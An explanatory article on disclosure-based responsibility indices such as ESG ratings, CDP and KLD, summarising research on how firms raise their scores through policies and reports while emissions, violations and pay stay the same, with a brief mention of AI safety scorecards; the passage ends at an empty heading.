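# When responsibility scores rise and corporate conduct does not: disclosure-based rankings and AI safety scorecards

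## What disclosure-based scores measure and what decoupling means

A responsibility index is a published score or ranking of companies on their social, environmental, governance or safety conduct. The best-known are environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, which commercial firms such as MSCI and Sustainalytics sell mainly to investors. Campaign groups and foundations publish other indexes for anyone to read. The Access to Medicine Index, for instance, ranks drug companies on what they do for patients in developing countries. More recently, several groups have begun to grade AI developers on safety.

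Most of these indices draw heavily on what companies publish about themselves, such as policies, sustainability reports and descriptions of which board committee oversees what. A company can therefore climb a ranking by publishing more and better documents while its emissions, injury rate or legal violations do not change.

### How an index turns answers into a score

A rater starts with a list of questions, which people in the trade call items, indicators or metrics. For each item *i* the rater gives the company a mark xᵢ, say from 0 to 100, and gives the item a weight wᵢ according to its importance. The weights add up to 1. The company's score is the weighted sum of its marks:

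S = Σ wᵢ xᵢ

Many commercial schemes add sector adjustments or penalties for scandals, but the core is still a weighted sum. Ten extra marks on an item with a weight of 0.3 add three points to S, whether the item concerns a published document or factory emissions.

A company can satisfy a disclosure item by publishing a policy, report, target or governance statement, whereas an outcome item concerns measured results.

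| Field | Disclosure item | Outcome item |
|---|---|---|
| Climate | Has the company published a target for cutting its emissions? | By how much did its emissions fall this year? |
| Labour | Does its code of conduct for suppliers limit working hours? | How many injuries did workers suffer per million hours worked? |
| AI safety | Has the developer published a safety framework, meaning a policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its most capable models? | In independent tests, how often did the model's safeguards fail to block dangerous requests? |

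The two columns differ in how a company earns marks. A disclosure item, for example, gives a company marks for publishing its injury rate, whatever the rate is, while an outcome item gives more marks for a lower rate, even if the company supplied the figure itself.

### How much of the scoring concerns results

*Putting the "S" in ESG* (O'Connor and Labowitz, 2017), a report from New York University's business school, examines how the social part of ESG is measured. It covers 1,753 indicators from 12 frameworks for judging companies on labour and human rights, and codes each by whether it measured a company's efforts or the effects of those efforts. Efforts included policies, training, audits, staff and money. Effects were things that had happened to people, such as accidents, wage levels or reported rights violations. Efforts made up 92% of the indicators and effects 8%, or about 140.

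Nearly half the indicators (46%) gave credit for transparency itself, and almost all of those concerned efforts. One came from Ranking Digital Rights, which ranks internet and telecommunications companies on privacy and free expression. That indicator covers whether a company clearly discloses if it shares each type of user information it collects. As O'Connor and Labowitz point out, the indicator doesn't specify what good conduct would be. A company that shares everything and discloses this could score as well on this indicator as one that shares nothing.

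The frameworks varied widely around the average. Of Bloomberg's social indicators, 51% measured effects, the highest share in the sample. In the six frameworks designed by human rights specialists, 98% of the indicators measured efforts, and three of the six had no effect indicators. This is odd, since the specialists presumably care most about effects. O'Connor and Labowitz suggest that these groups depend on public documents, whereas companies have reason to give more information to investors' data suppliers.

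The 92% includes more than disclosure items. Some of its indicators, such as audits and training budgets, require a company to act or spend money as well as report, and others are neutral background questions, such as the number of countries in which a company operates. In the first round of coding, at least two people classified each indicator, and they disagreed considerably. The researchers then revised the definitions, and one coder recoded all the indicators. Two of the 12 frameworks, the Global Reporting Initiative and the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board, are reporting standards that companies follow rather than ratings. The study also counted every indicator equally, whatever its weight in the framework. These problems seem unlikely to bring the figure down to about half, but it is better read as "the great majority" than as a precise measurement.

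A later and broader count gives a milder picture. The OECD's *Behind ESG ratings* (2025) examined over 2,000 metrics from eight major commercial rating products, covering environmental and governance questions as well as social ones. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, 68% of the metrics capture policies and activities, and 30% capture outputs such as emissions, accidents or pay gaps. Only 17% were numerical output measures. Part of the difference from the 2017 result probably comes from the subject matter, since carbon emissions are easier to quantify than rights violations.

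These are still counts of metrics, and the weights wᵢ matter just as much and are harder to see. O'Connor and Labowitz found that commercial raters generally keep their methods private. The OECD's *ESG metrics and ratings mapping and gap analysis* includes greater transparency about "metrics choices and weightings" among the aims it takes from a G20 work programme on sustainable finance. Even the number of questions can work as a hidden weight. Mirova notes that one product in the OECD sample had a single metric for greenhouse gas emissions and another had 47. The OECD's *ESG Investing* observes that the overall environmental score does not prioritise a company's carbon footprint or carbon intensity over its other metrics. Holt (2022), a financial journalist, reported the OECD's view that ratings should focus more on emissions and less on the disclosure of policies and objectives.

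### Why raters lean on disclosure items

Cost is the most obvious reason to rely on company disclosures. According to O'Connor and Labowitz, 92% of the world's 250 largest companies issued sustainability reports by 2015, averaging 98 pages, and a small team can read these online. The human rights rankings typically work this way. Buying data is more expensive. A client of one data supplier put the price at $50 or more per indicator, so 100 indicators on each of 100 companies would cost at least $500,000, excluding salaries.

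Disclosure items are also easy to compare across industries. A rater can ask a bank and a mining company "Does the company have a human rights policy?" and get answers in the same form, whereas comparing their injury rates would always favor the bank. But some of this comparability is superficial. In the 2017 sample, 35% of indicators used terms such as "social" or "human rights" without defining them, so two companies can both earn a "yes" for policies that have little in common.

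Scores based on documents are also easier to defend to companies than scores based on outcomes. Human rights rankings usually let companies comment on their results and correct mistakes. A rater can show that a document exists by sending a link, but a company can dispute the causes of an outcome, for example by arguing that an accident happened at a contractor's site or that the whole industry had a bad year. O'Connor and Labowitz, who want raters to measure effects, concede that impacts take a long time to appear and almost always have many causes.

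Outcome items have faults too. Many raters use "controversy" metrics, which track scandals and allegations. Sustainable Investor's *ESG Metrics Not Sufficient* quotes an OECD warning that a company with few controversies may be well run or may simply have attracted little scrutiny. Outcome figures also often come from the company itself. Electronics Watch's *The limitations of ESG data* (2025) cites the OECD study's findings that companies report more than 80% of the data on labour and human rights themselves, and that no metric the researchers found on social performance in supply chains came from any other source. A rater who replaces a disclosure item with an outcome item therefore still needs to check who measured the outcome.

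All this makes the preference for disclosure understandable. It does not make a published policy into evidence about working conditions.

### Decoupling

Sociologists had an explanation for such gaps long before ESG ratings became common. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) started from a puzzle about formal structure, meaning an organisation's departments, programmes, job titles and written policies. Researchers kept finding that people broke the rules, left decisions unimplemented and got the work done in other ways, even though the standard theory was that organisations have formal structures because they coordinate work efficiently.

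Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt much of their formal structure to gain legitimacy. Law, the professions and public opinion determine what a proper organisation ought to have. An organisation that adopts these elements looks responsible and modern, which helps it gain resources and survive whether or not they improve its work. Meyer and Rowan called the beliefs behind these elements "myths" because people take them for granted without checking the results. In one of their examples, organisations added safety and pollution programmes and specialists as these subjects became public issues and professions grew up around them.

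Structures adopted for this reason cause problems in practice, because general rules fit particular jobs badly and rules from different quarters contradict one another. If managers enforced them all and checked the results, they would mainly produce a public record of inefficiency and inconsistency. So they leave the policies in place for outsiders to see, while staff sort out the practical problems informally. Meyer and Rowan called this separation of structure from work decoupling. They thought its signs were vague goals, inspections that had become ceremonial, and the disappearance of performance data. In their example, hospitals treat patients and try to ignore information on cure rates.

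Meyer and Rowan expected more decoupling where outsiders have trouble judging the product. Customers and governments can inspect a car, but it is much harder to discredit a high school graduate. Conditions in a supplier's factory on another continent are also hard for outsiders to judge, and a responsibility index in effect scores companies against a list of what a proper company ought to have. The theory fits this case well, but Meyer and Rowan offered propositions and illustrations, and their paper does not show how common decoupling is among companies with ESG ratings.

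*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) reviewed the research that followed and concluded that it had concentrated only on policy–practice decoupling, in which a company adopts a policy but does not carry it out. In means–ends decoupling, the company carries out the policy but does not get the intended result. Bromley and Powell think this second kind is now more common and more consequential, because demands for accountability and transparency have pushed organisations to bring their practices into line with their policies. They also think that when it is unclear how means lead to ends, organisations build ever more complex monitoring structures, keep reforming themselves and often divert resources from their core goals.

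Suppose a clothing company's code of conduct limits working hours in its suppliers' factories. If nobody at the company checks the factories or raises the matter with them, that is policy–practice decoupling. Now suppose the company audits every factory every year and writes to each one that breaks the limit, but its own buyers keep placing rush orders. Everyone has done what the policy required, but the working week stays at 70 hours and the workers are no better off.

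A rater needs different evidence for each case. Asking for proof that the audits took place would expose the company that ignores its own code. The company with the useless audits could supply that proof and would look excellent on effort indicators, which count audits, so only a figure for hours worked would expose it.

Decoupling can happen without anyone being dishonest. Meyer and Rowan wrote that the confidence and good faith within such organisations is "in no way fraudulent". *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies. Companies under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordinating across the firm, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes emerged without anyone planning it.

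This is why decoupling and greenwashing are different accusations. Greenwashing, in the ordinary sense, involves misleading people about a company's environmental conduct. A company can be badly decoupled without doing this, for example if it publishes a climate policy, describes it accurately and reports in the same document that its emissions have not changed. A company can also greenwash without having a policy, by putting a false label on a product.

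Some researchers use the term more widely. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026) measures a company's disclosure by its score from CDP, an organisation that collects environmental data from companies by questionnaire. It compares that score with the company's emissions performance and counts the company as greenwashing if its disclosure is ahead. By this standard, the candid company with flat emissions could be a greenwasher. The measure may be a reasonable way to find gaps between disclosure and performance, but such a gap is not evidence that the company misled anybody.

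### An invented example

In this invented example, an index marks companies from 0 to 100 on three weighted items, and one company spends two years improving its score.

| Item | Weight | Mark before | Mark after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies | 0.50 | 20 | 80 |
| Governance statements | 0.25 | 40 | 80 |
| Outcomes | 0.25 | 50 | 50 |

Before the change the score is 0.50 × 20 + 0.25 × 40 + 0.25 × 50 = 32.5. Afterwards it is 0.50 × 80 + 0.25 × 80 + 0.25 × 50 = 72.5. The 40-point increase comes entirely from policies and governance statements. If outcomes had fallen from 50 to 0 over the same two years, the score would still have risen to 60. A company with perfect documents and the worst possible outcomes would score 75, while one with perfect outcomes and no documents would score 25.

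We can't tell from this example whether the 40-point gain is symbolic. A gain is symbolic if outcomes show no matching improvement when judged against comparable firms and after a reasonable delay, and the example includes neither the comparison nor the delay. A company that adopts a safety policy this spring still has to train its supervisors and replace its machines, so its injury rate may not fall for several years. Outcomes might also have worsened without the policy. If similar companies that changed nothing slipped from 50 to 35 over the same period, then staying at 50 was an improvement relative to them, which the score would not measure.

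## How firms raise their scores without changing outcomes

In the invented example, a company gained 40 points by improving its policies and governance statements. When a rater publishes its criteria or changes their weights, a real company usually looks for the points that are easiest to gain. Its staff then draft the missing policies and reports and reply when the rater asks for comments, none of which changes how the company treats its workers or handles its waste.

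### From published criteria to a new score

A company can target specific points only if it knows how they are awarded, and some raters publish this information. CDP publishes the scoring method for its questionnaire and the weight of each category in each sector. CDP (2023) listed 17 categories, including governance, targets and emissions, and CDP (2024) included a new one for environmental policies. CDP says the purpose of scoring is to "incentivize companies to measure and manage environmental impacts through disclosing to CDP". So a company that studies the method and fills in the form accordingly is doing part of what CDP wants, whether or not it also manages its impacts.

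A company that knows the criteria can compare how much each improvement would raise its score with how much it would cost. If raising the mark on item *i* by Δxᵢ costs cᵢ, and the item has weight wᵢ, the items with the highest wᵢΔxᵢ / cᵢ add the most points per dollar. As an invented example, suppose a human rights policy has a weight of 0.02 and a company can go from 0 to 100 on it for $20,000 of lawyers' time, which adds 2 points to its score. Safer machinery might cost $5 million and lift an injury item with a weight of 0.03 from 40 to 60, which adds 0.6 points. A manager whose only instruction is to raise the score will start with the policy. *Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings?* (Kiesel and Schnitzler, 2024) makes the same general point, that better reporting is cheaper and quicker than changing operations because it is mostly administrative work.

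Some managers don't try to raise their scores. Clementino and Perkins (2020), in *How do companies respond to environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings?*, interviewed companies operating in Italy and sorted their responses into four types, based on whether they conformed to ratings or resisted them on two dimensions of behaviour. The responses depended on whether managers believed a good score would bring material benefits and whether the changes suited the company's strategy. According to Kiesel and Schnitzler, who put the number of companies at 18, these firms mainly improved their disclosures rather than their performance. *Corporate Management of Environmental, Social, and Governance Ratings and Rating Divergence* (2026), a study of 13 listed German companies, also found four types, including "Passive Receivers" and "Selective Engagers". Both samples are too small to establish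 how common each response is, though they can reveal motives.

Once the documents exist, the company needs the rater to notice them. Some raters rely only on public information. Others talk to the company, and Sustainalytics is the best-studied case. *ESG Ratings Management* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, June 2024 working paper) quotes a 2017 methodology brief in which Sustainalytics said it sent a draft report to every company it researched and asked for feedback and updated information. The practice was still in place in 2021. Simon MacMahon, Sustainalytics' head of ESG research, wrote that new information did not always change a rating, but that his staff heard from people inside firms "who forcefully argue for their point of view".

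Companies should be able to review their scores before publication because raters make mistakes that companies can correct. But the review also shows a company its low marks and gives it a chance to submit material that will raise them.

### What happens when a criterion gains weight

Cornaggia and Cornaggia had unusually good data for studying this, because Sustainalytics updated its ratings every month and kept changing the weights. Their sample covers 300 firms from August 2009 to September 2019 and excludes banks, insurers and utilities. Sustainalytics used 163 criteria over the period, about 63 of them for the average firm in a given month. Each criterion had a weight and a raw score from 0 to 100. Cornaggia and Cornaggia test whether a firm's raw score on a criterion rises when Sustainalytics gives that criterion more weight for the firm, and how quickly.

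A simple comparison of weights and scores would mislead, since raw scores drifted upwards throughout the decade. The main regression therefore includes three sets of fixed effects, which are separate baselines that remove whatever the observations in a group have in common:

Raw scoreᵢ꜀ₜ = β·Weightᵢ꜀ₜ + (weights one month before and after) + firm × criterion + firm × month + criterion × month + error

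The firm-by-criterion baseline compares a mining company's score on water use with its usual score on water use, so a company that has always done well there doesn't affect the result. The firm-by-month baseline removes anything that raised all of a company's scores at once, such as the arrival of an energetic head of sustainability. The criterion-by-month baseline removes anything that moved every company's score on one criterion, such as a public campaign about board diversity. The coefficient β then measures whether a firm's score on a criterion rises, relative to its other scores and to other firms' scores on that criterion, when the weight on that score rises.

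A one-percentage-point increase in weight was associated with a 0.90-point increase in raw score in the same month (standard error 0.43). Scores did not fall when weights fell. This makes sense if firms respond by producing documents, since they are unlikely to withdraw a human rights policy when it becomes worth fewer points.

Cornaggia and Cornaggia also divided the 163 criteria into preparedness, disclosure and performance. Preparedness includes having a policy on money laundering, which a firm could write in a few weeks, while performance includes carbon intensity and staff turnover. The effect was largest and most statistically significant for preparedness.

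The effect on a firm's overall rating is minute. If a criterion's weight rises from the average of about 1.6% to 2.6%, an extra 0.90 points on that criterion adds roughly 0.02 points to the firm's total. The paper describes 0.90 points as about 14% of a typical change in raw score, but this "typical change" is the standard deviation of monthly changes, 6.56 points, in data where scores usually don't change from one month to the next.

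The average probably combines a few large jumps with many scores that do not change. Many criteria are close to yes-or-no questions, and the most common raw scores are 0 and 100. Even in the month when a criterion's weight rises, its raw score has only a few per cent chance of rising too. In the paper's appendix, for example, one anonymous firm's score for programmes to improve suppliers' environmental performance rose from 0 to 25 between September and October 2011, as the weight doubled from 1% to 2%. Another environmental criterion also rose in both weight and score. But three other scores rose without any increase in weight, including the largest jump, from 25 to 100 for programmes to reduce water use.

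The statistical evidence is also a bit fragile. The coefficient was positive in ten of the 11 years but significant in only five. When the regression uses monthly changes in both scores and weights, the response to weight increases is significant only at the 10% level and comes mainly from environmental criteria. In the main regression, the coefficients for the weight one month before and one month after are both negative, at −0.38 and −0.44, though neither is significant. Adding them to 0.90 leaves 0.08, so there is little evidence that a permanent increase in weight produces a lasting increase in score.

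### Whether conduct improved too

Cornaggia and Cornaggia used two sources outside the rating to check whether some firms had responded by behaving better. RepRisk, a news aggregator, records incidents that harm companies' reputations, and the US Environmental Protection Agency's Toxics Release Inventory records how many pounds of toxic chemicals firms release, treat, recycle or transfer.

For each source, they estimated the part of a raw score that the weights could predict, then tested whether that part predicted later conduct. It had no relation to the number of environmental, social or governance incidents over the next 12 months, even after they adjusted for how severe, novel or widely reported the incidents were. It also had almost no relation to toxic chemicals in the same year, the next year or two years later. The exceptions they point to, from a set of 21 tests restricted to performance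 criteria, were small declines in off-site treatment and transfers after two years. Both were significant only at the 10% level, which about two of 21 tests would reach by chance.

These null results are less informative than they look. The first step predicts raw scores from weights alone, so the "weight-driven" score is just the weight on a different scale. Two firms with the same weights get the same predicted score, even if one rewrote its environmental programme and the other ignored the new weights. Most firms did not react in any given month, so a real improvement at the few that did would be hard to detect. The outcomes also match the criteria only loosely. A firm could make progress on water use or with its suppliers without affecting its toxic releases.

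So the results fit the view that the gains were cosmetic, but they would also fit paperwork changes at many firms and modest improvement at a few.

### Who moved the score

Sustainalytics produces the weights, the raw scores and the final rating, so the company might not be responsible for the jump. The paper compares four explanations.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What Cornaggia and Cornaggia found |
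|---|---|---|
| Firms improve their conduct within the month | Fewer incidents and lower toxic releases | Almost no sign of either |
| Sustainalytics changes how it measures a criterion when it changes the weight | More volatile scores, with no particular direction | More volatile scores, but mainly upward movement |
| Sustainalytics favours criteria on which firms do well | Falling scores on a criterion before Sustainalytics drops it | Slightly rising scores, averaging 61.5 in the last month, against 47.6 for newly introduced criteria |
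| Firms influence the rater during the feedback stage | Stronger effects on easy items and at firms with ESG-minded investors or customers | The strongest effect on preparedness, and generally larger effects at firms with more ESG fund ownership or European revenue |

The paper favours the last explanation, which it calls ratings management. The timing supports it, because a response within the same month is feasible for a policy document but very fast for an operational change. But the evidence is circumstantial, because the paper uses scores and does not observe what any firm sent to Sustainalytics or told its analysts. The paper describes the investor pattern as "not stark", and its figures for European revenue come from a single snapshot in December 2022, which the researchers applied to earlier years.

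A change in the rater's own methods seems the hardest alternative explanation to dismiss. Analysts who start taking a criterion more seriously may search harder and find policies that a company published years ago. The company's score would then rise without it having done anything, even cosmetic. This possibility weakens the objection that a new method should lower some scores as well as raise others. The criterion-by-month baseline would remove the effect if analysts searched harder for every firm, but not if they did so only in the industries where the criterion's weight had risen.

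There is evidence that another rater's scores sometimes move this way. Cornaggia and Cornaggia cite a Bloomberg Businessweek review of 155 MSCI upgrades, which concluded that as many as half of the companies owed their upgrades to changes in methodology, reweightings or similar tweaks. MIT Sloan (2026) also describes a working paper, co-authored by Jess Cornaggia, that found evidence that the world's largest ESG ratings provider had held ratings steady even when the underlying data suggested a change.

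The 2009–2019 data also come from a product that Sustainalytics has since replaced. It changed its method substantially in October 2019, though it still asks companies for feedback at the end of the process.

### Three other ratings

Research on CDP supports the Sustainalytics findings. Callery replicated CDP's scoring method to compare what companies disclosed with the points available for each part of an answer. Companies put more effort into the parts worth more points, and they changed their disclosures when CDP changed those point values. On average, companies with higher ratings did not have better carbon emissions performance.

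This result adds to the Sustainalytics study because carbon emissions are close to what a climate rating is meant to measure, whereas toxic releases and news stories are only rough proxies for what an ESG score covers. It also suggests a drawback of transparency that critics of secretive raters tend to overlook. A detailed public method shows companies both what a rater wants and which answers will earn the most points for the least effort. Still, the average relationship could be zero even if some companies used the questionnaire to find and cut emissions, because others that only improved their answers could offset them.

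Kim, Kim and Park (2026), in *Do ESG Governance Ratings Reward Form over Substance?*, studied listed Korean firms that set up compensation committees, the board committees that oversee executives' pay. After a firm set one up, its overall ESG rating improved significantly, mainly because its governance rating rose. But the level of executives' pay did not change, nor did its sensitivity to the company's performance.

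This study is useful because the outcome it measures is closely related to the scored item. A compensation committee exists to deal with pay, so pay is the obvious place to look for an effect. The pay figures can't show whether the committees met and did their work, which would make this means–ends decoupling, or existed only on paper, which would make it policy–practice decoupling. They also don't prove that the committees were useless, since some firms may already have had sensible pay arrangements, and a committee might matter only when the board next hires a chief executive.

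The broadest evidence comes from a 2020 rule change at the data company Refinitiv. Until then, Refinitiv gave firms half the maximum score on any item they reported nothing about. In April 2020 it announced that missing information would earn no points. Ignoring Refinitiv's adjustments for how other firms perform, a company that reported nothing on items worth 20% of the total would lose 10 points (0.20 × 50) without doing anything differently.

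Kiesel and Schnitzler compared two downloads of Refinitiv's ESG scores for the same firms and years, one from February 2020 and one from September 2020. Refinitiv's revision between those dates lowered the scores of 86% of firms, and scores fell by an average of 7.8 points. Using data on 6,149 firms from 2018 to 2023, they also found that the firms whose scores the revision lowered most had the largest increases afterwards, both in Refinitiv's scores and in S&P Global's separate ESG scores.

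Much of this recovery came from reporting and formal structures. Among firms that lost more than 10 points, the share that had published a sustainability report rose from 40% before the change to more than 80% two years later. The share with a sustainability committee rose from under 40% to 60%. These firms also became more likely to answer S&P Global's survey. There was no corresponding rise in signatories to the United Nations Global Compact, a set of principles on responsible business, which is slightly surprising if firms were taking every symbolic step they could to gain points.

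The firms that rushed to publish reports were largely not the ones that became less carbon-intensive. Firms with high emissions tended to gain from the revision, possibly because their reporting was already well developed. High-intensity firms then reduced their carbon intensity (emissions relative to the size of the business) and their Scope 3 emissions (those arising among suppliers and customers). The results for absolute levels of carbon were not statistically significant.

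Kiesel and Schnitzler reject the conclusion that the new rules caused the rush to disclose. The firms that lost the most points had already begun to expand their reporting before April 2020. They were by definition the firms that reported least, so any general pressure to publish would have affected them most. The study is good evidence that firms can regain points by disclosing more, but much weaker evidence that a rater's penalty makes them do so.

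### Publishing the harmless figures

Companies that already measure their environmental impacts can also improve their image by choosing which figures to publish. Suppose a manufacturer tracks ten environmental indicators, two of which account for 90% of the damage it does. If it publishes only the other eight, it has disclosed 80% of its indicators but 10% of its damage. An index that counts disclosed indicators would give it a high score.

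*Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (2016), by Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, examined selective disclosure among 4,750 public companies headquartered in 45 countries, using data for 2004–2007. It treated a company as disclosing selectively to the extent that the company revealed many relatively unimportant indicators while leaving out the important ones.

In an earlier working paper with the same title, Marquis and Toffel found that companies that did more environmental damage disclosed less selectively. They explained why either result was plausible in theory. Dirty companies have more to hide, but regulators and campaigners also watch them more closely, which makes it riskier for them to publish a flattering selection.

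Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016) report in *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure*, a plain-language summary of their research, that environmentally damaging companies were especially unlikely to disclose selectively if their home country had many environmental campaign groups, or strong civil liberties and political rights. The same was true of companies in more globalised countries and those listed on a foreign stock exchange, where listing rules usually require more openness. The researchers attribute the first two patterns to scrutiny and the other two to norms of transparency that managers absorb.

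Countries with many campaign groups and strong civil liberties differ from others in many other ways, so it is hard to be sure which feature explains the study's result. The data are also nearly two decades old, from a time when far fewer companies published such reports. And the study measures how honestly disclosures represent a company's impacts, not how large those impacts are.

### Improvements these studies could miss

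Some improvements take longer than the periods the studies cover. Cornaggia and Cornaggia follow incidents for a year and toxic releases for two, but a firm may not refit a plant for five or ten years. Kiesel and Schnitzler suggest that any effect on the carbon emissions of firms that lost points in 2020 may also come later, because many of those firms were only beginning to set up sustainability reporting.

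Other improvements never enter the data. RepRisk depends on news coverage, and a factory that stops cheating workers of overtime pay does not make the news. Better conduct can even make the figures look worse. If a company starts recording minor injuries it used to ignore, its reported injury rate goes up.

Most of these studies compare rated firms with one another, so they would miss an improvement that all rated firms shared. If the spread of ESG ratings had persuaded every large company to take supplier audits a little more seriously, the criterion-by-month baseline in the Sustainalytics study would remove that improvement, and Callery's comparison of higher-rated with lower-rated companies would not reveal it either. To detect such an effect, researchers would need to compare rated companies with similar unrated ones.

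## Whether higher-scoring firms have better outcomes

Researchers studying Sustainalytics, CDP and Refinitiv looked mainly at how companies respond when a rater changes its rules. Others check whether companies with high scores later pollute less or break fewer laws than companies with low ones. They are testing predictive validity, or how well a score predicts later outcomes that the rater did not use to compute it.

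### How the test works

The researcher takes each company's score in one year and its results some time later from an independent source, such as a regulator's records. A regression then compares companies of similar size in the same industry:

Outcomeᵢ,ₜ₊₂ = β·Scoreᵢ,ₜ + size + industry + year + error

If a high score is good and the outcome is harmful, such as tonnes of toxic waste, β should be negative. Without the industry term, β would mainly reflect the fact that software companies pollute less than steelmakers.

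A rater could pass this test by copying old pollution figures into its scores, because companies that pollute heavily one year usually do so the next. A stricter version therefore adds the company's own past results:

Outcomeᵢ,ₜ₊₂ = β·Scoreᵢ,ₜ + γ·Outcomeᵢ,ₜ + size + industry + year + error

Now β should differ from zero only if the score contains useful information that the past record lacks, such as a sound judgement that new managers will clean up the company's plants.

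The researcher also needs the scores as the rater originally published them. Refinitiv rewrote its historical scores in a 2020 revision. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner found that shares in high-scoring companies had outperformed in the rewritten data but not in the original data, according to Tayan's *ESG Ratings*, a review of research on the industry.

A useful rating can also fail the test if a bad score embarrasses a company into cleaning up, because the predicted pollution then never happens. This may well happen, since Chatterji and Toffel found that firms that initially received poor ratings later improved their environmental performance more than other firms did, according to the Dutch site Duurzaam Ondernemen.

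### Past harms and good practices as predictors

*How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, working paper 2007, journal article 2009) ran both versions of the test on ratings from KLD, one of the oldest social raters and the one academics used most. KLD gave each company a yes or no on seven environmental "concerns", such as substantial emissions or recent fines, and seven "strengths", such as a strong pollution prevention programme. Several of the concerns record past harms, while most of the strengths record good practices.

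The sample covered 588 large American companies between 1991 and 2003, and most of the outcome data came from the Environmental Protection Agency. The table shows the difference in outcomes associated with one additional concern, first without and then with a regression control for the company's past record.

| Outcome | Sample average | One more concern | One more concern, allowing for past record |
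|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic emissions | – | Nearly three times as high | 33% higher |
| Value of penalties | $2,040 a year | 69% higher | 50% higher |
| Number of penalties | 1.06 a year | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| Chance of a major spill | 14.0% | 16.6% | 16.1% |

The emissions row compares each rating with emissions from the same year, so it is not quite a forecast. The study used same-year emissions because the agency published the figures two years late, so KLD could not yet have looked them up when it rated the firms.

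The total number of strengths had no large or statistically significant relationship with any of these outcomes. Chatterji and colleagues also looked separately at the two strengths that most clearly concern the quality of environmental management. Companies with KLD's pollution prevention strength had somewhat lower emissions, fewer spills and smaller penalties, but the differences could have been due to chance. Companies that KLD credited with well-maintained plants had significantly fewer major spills. Companies that KLD praised for beneficial products had higher emissions and more penalties than others in their industry.

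KLD's ratings added little to what anyone could learn from the public record. A model with KLD's 14 items explained about 74.5% of the variation in emissions between companies. A model with past emissions instead of the KLD items explained 83.1%, and one with both explained 83.2%. For predicting emissions, an investor who already had the past emissions data would gain almost nothing from KLD's ratings, but an investor without that data would gain more.

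Good practices may still matter. The study covered only facilities in the United States and measured only harms, so a company that invented a cleaner product would get no credit for it. KLD's strengths were analysts' judgements about practices, which are noisier than a record of fines, and noise makes any real effect harder to find.

KLD did better on other subjects. *Effectiveness of the KLD Social Ratings as a Measure of Workforce Diversity*, published in *Business & Society*, found that KLD's diversity and governance ratings predicted later performance, and that past performance did not fully explain this. Diversity and governance may be easier to rate because the practice and the result are often nearly the same. For example, a company that appoints more women to its board changes both its policy and the outcome.

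### Process and outcome as separate dimensions

A similar split appears when researchers combine several raters. *Triangulating Environmental Performance* (Delmas, Etzion and Nairn-Birch, 2013) used five measures of 475 large American companies from 2004 to 2007. Two were KLD's total strengths and total concerns. Two came from SAM, a Swiss company that surveys firms, and covered environmental reporting and "eco-efficiency". The fifth was the data company Trucost's dollar estimate of the damage each company did.

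They then used principal component analysis, which replaces many overlapping measures with a few underlying dimensions. Two dimensions accounted for 79.5% of the variation in the five measures. The first, which they called environmental processes, combined KLD's measure of strengths with the two SAM scores and explained 46.3%. The second, environmental outcomes, combined KLD's measure of concerns with Trucost's damage figure and explained 33.2%.

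These percentages describe the five measures that Delmas and colleagues chose, so they don't mean that 46% of a typical rating concerns process. Three of the five measures belong to the first dimension, which made it more likely to have the larger share. The labels are also approximate, since eco-efficiency compares a company's use of water and energy with its emissions and waste, which sounds more like an outcome. The paper also reports a version in which the two dimensions can overlap, with shares of 53.4% and 41.3%. Delmas and colleagues add these to get nearly 95%, but the sum counts some variation twice because of the overlap.

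Delmas and colleagues conclude that knowing a company's processes is little help in predicting its outcomes. Their main calculation can't establish this because it forces the process and outcome dimensions to be uncorrelated. The correlations between the original measures are more informative and slightly alarming. Companies with higher SAM reporting scores tended to have higher damage figures from Trucost (a correlation of 0.32, on a scale from −1 to 1) and more concerns recorded by KLD (0.44).

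### Company size

Much of this pattern probably comes from company size. Large companies produce more, so they do more total damage, and they can afford more people to write reports. Disclosure scores and total damage would therefore rise together even if reporting had no effect on damage.

Delmas and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much company size explains the correlation between reporting and damage. In the smaller sample they used for their financial tests, that correlation was 0.25. Size correlated with both reporting (0.38) and damage (0.47). Holding size constant with the standard partial correlation formula reduces the 0.25 to about 0.09, but it reduces the correlation between reporting and KLD's concerns only from 0.37 to 0.26. Industry might explain some of what remains, because oil and chemical companies pollute more and also face more pressure to report.

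*Do ESG funds make stakeholder-friendly investments?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2022) cites a 2020 study by Drempetic, Klein and Zwergel, which found that ESG scores depend mainly on how much a company discloses, and hence on its size, rather than on what it discloses.

Suppose two companies behave equally well and would each average 60 marks on the items they answer. The large one has a sustainability department and answers 90 of 100 items, while the small one answers 40. If the rater scores blanks as zero, the large company gets 54 and the small one 24. If the rater fills blanks with an industry average of 50, they get 59 and 54. According to Tayan, FTSE Russell assumes the worst about missing data, whereas MSCI appears to assume the average.

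Large companies' harms are also easier to notice, so small companies that polluted heavily for their size were more likely to escape attention. KLD flagged 81% of the companies with the highest total emissions, but only 53% of those with the highest emissions relative to sales.

Controlling for company size removes most of these distortions. But Tayan points out that large companies may get higher ratings partly because they have more money to spend on environmental and social programmes. If those programmes work, comparing only companies of the same size will miss some of the benefit.

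### ESG scores against violations and emissions

Raghunandan and Rajgopal compared 147 American funds that called themselves ESG funds with 2,428 ordinary funds from the same managers in the same years, between 2010 and 2018. The companies held by the ESG funds had higher ESG scores and were more likely to disclose their carbon emissions. But these companies also had more violations of labour and environmental law and emitted more carbon per dollar of revenue.

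Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that ESG scores were correlated with how much companies voluntarily disclosed and how much news coverage they received, but not with their compliance records or actual emissions.

Size might explain part of the violations result, since inspectors have more chances to find a violation at a company with 500 workplaces than at one with five. It explains higher emissions per dollar of revenue less convincingly. But only 20% of the companies in Trucost's North American database disclosed their emissions, and Trucost estimated the rest. Delmas and colleagues explain that when Trucost lacks company data, it may use a model built on industry statistics. Such an estimate can't fully reflect that one steelmaker is cleaner than another, so even an accurate score would match it poorly.

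### Promises and results

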